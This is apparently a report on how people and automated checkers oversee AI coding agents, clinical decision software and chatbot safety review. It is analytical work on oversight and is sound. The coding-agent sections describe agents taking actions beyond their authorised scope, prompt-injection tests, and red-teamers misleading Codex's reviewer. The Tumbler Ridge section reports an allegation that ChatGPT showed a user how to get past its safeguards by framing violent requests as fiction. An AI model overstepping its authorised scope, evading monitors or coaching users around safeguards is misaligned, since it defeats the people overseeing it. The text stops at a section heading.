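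That is probably right, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a command. A user may choose the on-screen option "No, keep planning" because the plan is clumsy or incomplete, even if it isn't dangerous.

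An advantage of plans is that users are deciding about something they know. A developer may not be able to predict what a long shell command will do, but usually knows whether the job includes touching the billing database. One decision about a plan also replaces dozens of small ones. But a plan to "remove outdated test files" can be sensible, and the agent can still pick the wrong files an hour later. When a user approves a plan, the first option Claude Code offers is to continue in auto mode, where the classifier checks the individual commands. Nobody has published a test of how many dangerous actions this combination stops.

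### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic designed the study, owns the product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. An outside company recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias. But Anthropic's article doesn't list the dangerous commands or give the number of different ones. If those commands resembled the examples in the classifier's own rules, the 89% would overstate the classifier's performance.

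The testers also had nothing at stake, because they were working on someone else's code in an environment that existed only for the study. A developer whose own customer records were at risk might check more carefully. That developer would also recognise names that a stranger wouldn't, such as the address of the live database.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher figure among people who also had no stake. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. They blocked 68% of the other six when a phone call to the airport is excluded, which 30 of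 34 people allowed and few would consider dangerous.

Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain English. More than a third of them concerned something the user hadn't asked for, so participants soon had a reason to pay attention. The session also took only about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many good ones. The low figure may well describe how people behave with the prompts that coding agents show them, but it is not a fixed limit on human ability.

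Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

This comparison wasn't randomised. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have chosen it because their work was riskier. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the software flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions. The manual sessions would include about six serious cases and the auto mode sessions about seven, so auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. Anthropic didn't publish the flagging rates. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

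In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post about Anthropic's article, the blogger and developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the main point, that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he asked for more independent evidence.

### Independent tests on unclear requests

Two outside groups have tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 jobs, such as cancelling tasks or clearing out old files, without making clear which items it could touch. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized actions, partly because more than a third of all changes were of a kind it permits without consulting the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3%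 of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues say their results reflect a different workload and don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 jobs in November to find out why such checks fail. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, then replayed the same recorded actions to each product's checker, with and without a sentence stating the job's limits. A typical sentence said the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular person and project.

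| Out-of-scope actions approved | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the agent worked | 54% | 93% | 80% |
| Rechecked with the original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Rechecked with the limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |

False alarms also fell, from 10–42% of legitimate actions to 2% or 3%. Using a stronger model as the checker did not help Codex or Qwen Code. It appeared to help Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and the software counts a refusal as a block.

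Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker could have applied it. Stating the limits helped the agents as well as the checkers. When all three agents repeated the jobs with the limits stated, none proposed an action outside them, and the share of jobs that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

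These figures are tentative because Claude Code proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three occasions. Yang and colleagues also took the limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, whereas a real user in a hurry would leave some out.

Even so, the experiment suggests that users' attention is much better spent telling the agent its limits at the start than clicking through prompts, because the user usually knows whose files the agent may delete and the classifier doesn't. But it is hard to get people to set limits in advance. Yan let one group of participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved most of the overreach when the assistant asked, and blocked only about 40% of it overall. Claude Code's users have tended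 towards the opposite mistake of writing rules that allow almost anything, which also leaves the software without clear limits.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI introduced a similar system for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, and used to ask the user whenever it needed to do something outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests instead. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer can use the results of earlier commands, which Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive, and can run its own read-only checks. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, stop Codex's current turn. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer examines the retry too.

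In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex then found a safer alternative in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

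The sandbox removed nearly 93% of the decisions before a person or an automated reviewer had to judge them. OpenAI therefore advises companies with too many reviews to improve the sandbox's boundaries before making the reviewer more lenient.

On invented cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer caught 90.3%. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison like Anthropic's between the reviewer and people. To measure convenience, it checked how often the reviewer approved requests that users had approved, which was 99.1% of the time. If users approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, agreeing with them doesn't show good judgement. Trębacz and colleagues caution that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, sometimes misled the reviewer, and that Auto-review can't be relied on to expose a model that hides its intentions.

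Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Across 72 scenarios with ten attempts each, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Those two figures are weaker evidence about the automatic checks than they seem. With every permission check turned off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the models had resisted nearly all of them and auto mode had little left to stop. Auto-review made a much bigger difference, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without it. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

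A separate exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did test the classifier itself. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Attacks designed to defeat the classifier are harder to catch than ordinary mistakes, so this rate doesn't apply to everyday use.

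### Which changes a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such systems, and its current documentation repeats the warning for sensitive operations.

This advice seems to conflict with a study in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. It makes sense only if the review is of a different kind from the one in the study. Claude Code allows for that, because a user can write a rule that forces a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode, and another that blocks a command in every mode. A team could let the classifier handle routine work, forbid the agent to delete backups, and require a named engineer to approve each release to customers.

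The prompt would also have to give that engineer useful information. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the user can undo an action, and how. Deleting a file that has a backup and deleting the only copy can look identical in a shell command. An engineer who gets two such prompts a week, about a system they know well, is far better placed to catch dangerous changes than a tester on the sixtieth prompt of the day, though nobody has yet measured how many the engineer would catch.

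## Clinical alerts: a prescribing block and an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Medical trials have tested software that warns practising clinicians or blocks their orders, and have tracked what happened to their patients. The newest of these trials tested AI Consult, a language model that checks clinicians' records at Penda Health, a network of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus an internship and often has no doctor nearby to ask. As the clinical officer fills in the patient's electronic record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each completed part and returns a colour. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the three colours: green means no concern, yellow is a bell icon that the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the clinician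 must acknowledge before going on. After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still carry on as planned.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, attributed a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose to a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the recommendations helpful and says the rest are rarely wrong.

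### What the randomised trial found

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, need for emergency care, missed diagnoses, inappropriate prescriptions and deaths. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures without knowing which group the clinician was in.

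Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients benefited.

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. At one clinic, AI Consult clinicians saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and the others saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. In a hypothetical case, treatment normally fails for 1% of patients at clinic A and 3% at clinic B, and the tool cuts both rates by a fifth. Clinicians using the tool would have 80 failures if they saw 1,000 patients at A and 3,000 at B, while the others would have only 60 if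 they saw 3,000 at A and 1,000 at B. Adjusting for the clinic corrects this, but the apparent benefit then depends on a statistical model fitted to fewer than 200 failures.

The trial was also far too small to detect an effect of this size. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

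The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so this could mean 2,000 fewer failures annually, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The language model cost four cents per patient. If the best estimate is right, each failure avoided cost $8 in model fees, which would be very cheap.

The evidence on clinicians' records is clearer. The family physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. However, clinicians could copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may be GPT-4o's own text. Narrower measures of what clinicians did differed little between the groups. Among patients with a fever, 42% received proper antibiotic treatment in the AI Consult group and 46% in the other,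 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Good advice ignored and bad advice adopted

The family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

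The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians fully complied with the advice in 195 cases. Even if all of those were among the 716 unjustified responses, clinicians departed from the advice without good reason in 521 of the other 805 cases, or 65%. The main problem with these alerts was therefore under-reliance. This may explain part of the lost benefit, though the trial can't show how patients would have fared if clinicians had complied.

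An earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, had more worrying results. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. They found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), and the harmful recommendation appeared in the final record in 67 of those. The tool's advice fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 cases, but clinicians changed nothing in 62% of all records.

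So clinicians left most records unchanged, yet more than half of the harmful recommendations ended up in the record. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a clinician may have planned the same mistake before seeing the advice. They still suggest that knowing the patient only partly protects against bad advice.

Penda's own staff had audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, a sample of 100 should contain about eight harmful cases, and finding none by chance would be very unlikely. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, which is a good reason not to rely on a vendor's or operator's own safety audit.

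### Getting clinicians to use it

*A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* covers 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, when the tool still worked only on request. Clinicians used it in 21.7% of these visits, with use rising from 4% to 47% over the period. According to the study, overconfident clinicians will tend not to ask for advice, and they may be the ones who need it most.

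Penda therefore made the new version run automatically. Penda first considered checking the record when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so the check now runs whenever the clinician moves out of an important field in the record. Clinicians also used to wait in case an alert was still coming, and Penda solved this by adding the green tick.

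Setting the threshold for red took several attempts. The tool initially flagged too many gaps in patients' medical histories. The flags were reasonable, but Penda's clinicians would have had to change how they take notes dramatically, so Penda made the rule more lenient. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, still trigger a red alert.

Korom and colleagues studied this version from 30 January to 18 April 2025, shortly before the trial. Their paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. After some departures, 57 clinicians had access and 49 did not. The software also ran silently for those without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

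A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing about AI Consult. Clinicians spent the first month getting used to the tool. In March, Penda began what it called active deployment, in which respected colleagues coached the clinicians, managers discussed cases in which a red alert had helped, and each clinician received a personal score and a ranking against the others.

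| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | From March |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The published figures imply that from March, about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% of those without it had a diagnostic error, and about 49% and 57% had a treatment error. These rates are very high, and the raters' agreement on what counted as an error was only fair (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect).

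The personal score was based on how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. At the start, this happened in 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference. The share later fell to 20% for clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% for the others. But clinicians can clear a red alert by changing what they type without changing the treatment, and a ranking gives them a reason to do so. The physicians' ratings suggest that this doesn't explain the whole gain, since the physicians also found larger reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors after March.

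The change can't all be attributed to coaching. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the instructions and fixed a fault that made the alerts too slow, and clinicians gained practice over time. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap. Korom and colleagues are probably right that the effort to change habits mattered, but the study had no group that received the improved software without the coaching.

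One death during the first month shows why an alert has to reach the clinician. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not yet reliably visible.

The median visit also took longer with AI Consult (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0). Avoiding one diagnostic error took about 18 visits, or roughly an hour of extra work. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool may not always lengthen visits.

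As in the trial, patients did not clearly do better with AI Consult. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and about six in ten patients did not respond. Whether patients seek help elsewhere can also be a misleading measure of good care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help outside Penda (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

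OpenAI funded the earlier study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis, so the trial is the better evidence. But the trial may understate what the tool can do. It added no incentives to follow the advice, and it began four days after the earlier study ended, in almost the same clinics, so some clinicians in its control group had probably used AI Consult for weeks. In the earlier study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among the tool's users, which suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. Any who carried that learning into the control group would have reduced the measured difference between the two groups.

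### A block on prescribing two drugs together

Since clinicians ignored so much good advice, a hospital might prefer to block dangerous orders. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a trial, published in 2010, on orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Strom called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

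The trial randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. If a clinician in the first group ordered one of the two drugs for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together, a pop-up blocked the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could override the block by entering one particular reason, preventing a type of pneumonia, or by telephoning the pharmacist. The second group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, in which a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber.

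The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the blocked group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the group with the usual safeguard. The desired response was about four times as common with the block, but clinicians in that group still reordered the drug after 43% of alerts.

Four patients in the blocked group then had to wait for treatment they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the second group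 would be unethical. It agreed on the condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm.

If the blocked group had responded at the same rate as the other group, about 26 of its 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the block produced about 85 more. One treatment was delayed for every 21 extra orders that clinicians dropped. Whether the block was worth those delays depends on how many of the patients whose orders were dropped would have bled, which can't be determined from a count of reorders. That count could even include, as a success, a patient who needed the drug and went without it.

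The software in this trial was a fixed rule, not an AI model, and it needed no judgment to detect that a patient had orders for both drugs. Four patients were treated late because the rule did not account for enough exceptions, so better detection would not have helped them. Some 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both drugs, and the combination can be the right choice for some of them, such as people with HIV. A block based on an AI classifier can fail in the same way and can also misclassify the case.

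### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Most drug warnings are easier to dismiss than Strom's. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of alerts about drug interactions. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) analyzed 16 studies and put the average at 90%.

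A high override rate can result from unnecessary alerts as well as from careless clinicians. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. If clinicians override 80 of 100 alerts, anywhere from two or three to more than 70 of those overrides could be mistakes. At the low end, the hospital should remove most of the alerts, and at the high end it should find out why clinicians dismiss them. Many clinicians gave a reason such as "will monitor", which doesn't show whether the override was appropriate. The review also found no consistent measure of alert fatigue, the clinical counterpart of approval fatigue among coding agents' users.

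By comparison, Penda's clinicians completely ignored only 23% of the red alerts that the trial's physicians reviewed. AI Consult's advice is specific to the patient, which may help. But it can also contain several recommendations, and a clinician who follows one of them counts as partly compliant, whereas with a drug alert the choice is usually to drop the order or keep it.

Changing a prescription doesn't necessarily help the patient. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies covering 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians changed their prescribing, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed a broader set of 69 studies,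 and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. That review also included other kinds of alert, such as checks on doses and laboratory results, which may be more useful than interaction warnings.

### What carries over to checking a chatbot

AI Consult checks the work of a clinician who has already examined the patient and can compare an alert with the view they have formed. When the heart-rate alert appeared, Njeri could pick up a stethoscope and get new evidence within seconds. Someone who reviews a chatbot's reply usually has only the conversation, as did the clinicians who audited chatbots with DialogGuard.

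Mistakes were also far more common in the Kenyan records than harmful replies are likely to be in a chatbot's traffic. Only 18% of the phone company's daily flags were correct, because so few of its replies were harmful. If half of the replies had been harmful, about 98% of the same filter's flags would have been correct. Roughly half of Penda's visits had a mistake in treatment by the physicians' standard, so frequent interruptions would waste much less attention at Penda than at the phone company.

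The lessons about timing and uptake are easier to transfer. Advice is most useful before a person has committed to an answer. A warning comes late if a customer has already read half of a chatbot's streamed reply, much as it does if a patient is already on the way to the pharmacy. A company that adds an advisory tool should also check whether anyone acts on the warnings, as Penda did, because for a month AI Consult's red alerts were mostly sound but had very little effect.

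Strom's trial illustrates the risk of allowing too few exceptions to a block. The only exception on the screen covered one medical reason, and clinicians with any other reason had to phone. A company that blocks a chatbot's replies could record why staff override the block and turn the common reasons into exceptions. It would also need to follow up some blocked conversations, since Strom's team found the four delays while monitoring patients.

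The phone company could copy the Kenyan arrangement more closely by having a support agent write the replies and software check them. If the agent had drafted the cheerful confirmation, a yellow alert could highlight the customer's remarks about sleep and the divorce before the agent sent it. The agent could then phone the customer to ask about them, which is the closest a support agent can come to examining a patient.

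## OpenAI's review of a flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI staff had to decide whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police, based mainly on conversations that described gun violence. They closed the account but did not report the user. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide.

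The best first-hand source is a 26 February letter from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's artificial intelligence minister. Most of what is known about the debate inside the company comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report and lawsuits that no court has decided.

### Three decisions about one account

| Decision | Question | Result in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
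| Detecting a risk | Does a person need to look at this? | Software flagged the account and sent it to reviewers |
| Closing the account | Did the user break OpenAI's rules? | OpenAI banned the account |
| Reporting the person | Is the user likely to hurt someone soon? | OpenAI decided that the case fell short of its threshold |

The second and third decisions need different evidence. Reviewers can usually tell from the text whether a user broke the rules, but they may learn very little from it about what the user will do next. A mistaken report can also do more harm than a mistaken ban. A wrongly banned user loses a chatbot account and can appeal, while a wrongly reported one may have to deal with armed officers. It can therefore be reasonable to ban someone without reporting them.

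A ban does very little to protect anyone the user might hurt, though, and it closes the account in which the software had detected the danger.

Unlike the testers who approved dangerous commands while clicking through Anthropic's prompts, OpenAI's reviewers don't seem to have been careless. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays the *Journal*'s report, about a dozen employees discussed the user's messages. The software caught the case and people took it seriously, so the dispute is about the third decision.

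### What the threshold required

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary wrote in the letter that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Planning is a narrower test than risk, because someone who describes shootings for several days without naming a place or a date may be a serious risk without showing any sign of a plan.

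The word "imminent" could also have made the rule a bad one, even if reviewers applied it correctly, because it gave them no clear reason to report a person who might become dangerous later. The shooting came eight months after the ban, so a reviewer who concluded in June that no attack was imminent was, strictly speaking, right.

Some of the employees saw the messages as warning signs of real violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. In a complaint filed on 8 December, the husband of one of the victims alleges that OpenAI's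 investigators recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice, partly out of concern for its reputation and valuation.

OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that its valuation or public image played a part, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Altman wrote to the town in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

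The remedy depends on which account is right, and the public evidence doesn't establish that. If the reviewers applied a strict rule correctly, OpenAI needs a better rule. If trained investigators thought the case qualified and managers disagreed, a better rule might not be enough, because managers could overrule the investigators again. OpenAI would then also need to decide who has the final say, and perhaps let investigators refer a case without a manager's consent.

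### The second account

The user opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered the second account only after the user's name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

Much of the most alarming material may therefore date from after the June review. The December complaint alleges that the user continued to discuss violence on another account, and that ChatGPT explained how to avoid its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. If so, OpenAI's failure to recognise the returning user mattered at least as much as its decision not to call the police, because OpenAI missed a chance to review the case again with more evidence.

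In a motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These totals don't show how many refusals came from each account. If many came from the user's second account, ChatGPT was repeatedly refusing its requests while nobody connected it to the earlier ban. A simple safeguard would be to send an account to a reviewer after a set number of refusals for violence.

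Refusals can also push a user to other AI tools. OpenAI says that after ChatGPT gave a series of safer answers in autumn 2025, the user complained about the new model and said they were switching. The user's ChatGPT use then fell by more than 90%, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The drop may be a success for ChatGPT's safety training, but it also left OpenAI with much less to review.

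### The referral rules since the shooting

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to find an imminent risk. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today.

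The letter dates OpenAI's work with these experts to "several months ago", so some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If OpenAI had reviewed its recent bans under the new criteria, it might have reconsidered the June case before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review. It would be sensible for any company that loosens its threshold, because the company already has the records.

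OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the current process:

1. Classifiers, reasoning models and other software look for signs of violence.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged messages with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on.
3. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria.
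4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

OpenAI also promised Canada that it would give Canadian police a direct contact, improve its detection of returning users and regularly check the thresholds its software uses to flag conversations. Those thresholds deserve as much attention as the referral rule, because reviewers never see conversations the software doesn't flag.

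OpenAI accepts less responsibility in court than its policy might suggest. It argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like the one a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also points out that more than 10,000 messages contain no reference to the school or to anyone who is suing. The victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The court has scheduled a hearing on the motion for 11 February 2027. A company can report more than the law requires without accepting a legal duty to do so, but it can also drop a voluntary policy at any time, so users and the public have some interest in how the court rules.

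### What a lower threshold would gain and cost

If OpenAI had reported the account to the police in June 2025, they would have had eight months to act before the shooting. They might also have known things that OpenAI's reviewers did not. Police had already gone to the family's home after the user started a fire, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). The user had also posted about guns on Reddit and apparently made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting. Each of these is weak evidence alone, but combined with the ChatGPT conversations, they might have persuaded an officer to investigate.

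A warning to the police might have changed nothing. They already had some reason for concern, and a report of violent conversations with no target or date may not have given them grounds to do much more. Nobody can say how likely it is that a warning would have prevented the shooting.

A looser rule for reporting users to police would also report more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Many people write violent fiction, describe angry fantasies or ask about past attacks. In an invented example, reviewers look at 10,000 flagged users, five of whom will later attack someone. A strict rule might report 50 users, including two of the five, and a looser rule might report 1,000, including four. The looser rule would give police a chance to stop two more attackers, but it would also report 948 more harmless people. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting. They might feel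 differently if armed police visited most of the 948, or if the extra reports left officers too busy to follow up the four about future attackers.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only the user's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life or helped to jail an innocent man. In either case, investigators should get both sides of the conversation, because a message can mean something different if the chatbot suggested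 the subject.

Human review reduces users' privacy even before any referral. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If people expect that reviewers or the police may read what they type, some with violent thoughts will probably stop discussing them with ChatGPT. The harmless ones would avoid an intrusion, but OpenAI could lose a warning sign and a chance to steer someone towards help.

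The change to the criteria seems right on balance. Requiring a target, a method and a date would miss many dangerous people, and OpenAI's reversal on the June account is good evidence that the old test was too narrow. It is much harder to say how far to lower the threshold.

### Why the warning looks clearer now

Anyone who reads the June conversations today knows that a shooting followed. The reviewers had to compare the account with similar-looking ones, most of whose users presumably never attacked anyone. OpenAI hasn't published how many such accounts it reviewed in 2025 or how many it banned without a referral, so outsiders can't tell whether the June account stood out or was one of hundreds like it.

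The recent figures have the same gap. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 and says they helped disrupt violent plans. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The total also does not distinguish referrals that stopped an attack from those that frightened a harmless user, such as a novelist. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data and reports of child exploitation (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but not reports of planned violence.

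The public hears about this kind of review mainly when it fails badly. Cases in which reviewers rightly left someone alone stay private, as they should. Judging the whole system by Tumbler Ridge would therefore almost automatically favour a lower threshold for acting.

On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of most of the user's conversations, except practical advice on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations will help people judge OpenAI's decision about the account, but they can't show how it compared with other accounts.

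OpenAI could test its new criteria for police referrals without identifying anyone. It could mix the June account into a few hundred old cases, remove the names and outcomes, and ask outside experts to apply the old and new criteria. This would give a fair estimate of how many more people would be referred to the police under the new criteria. It would reveal little about how many attacks the new criteria would catch, because very few of those users will have attacked anyone. OpenAI could publish the result in the safety reports it has promised every six months from early 2027, though it hasn't committed to including figures on bans or referrals.

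### Alerts to a trusted contact

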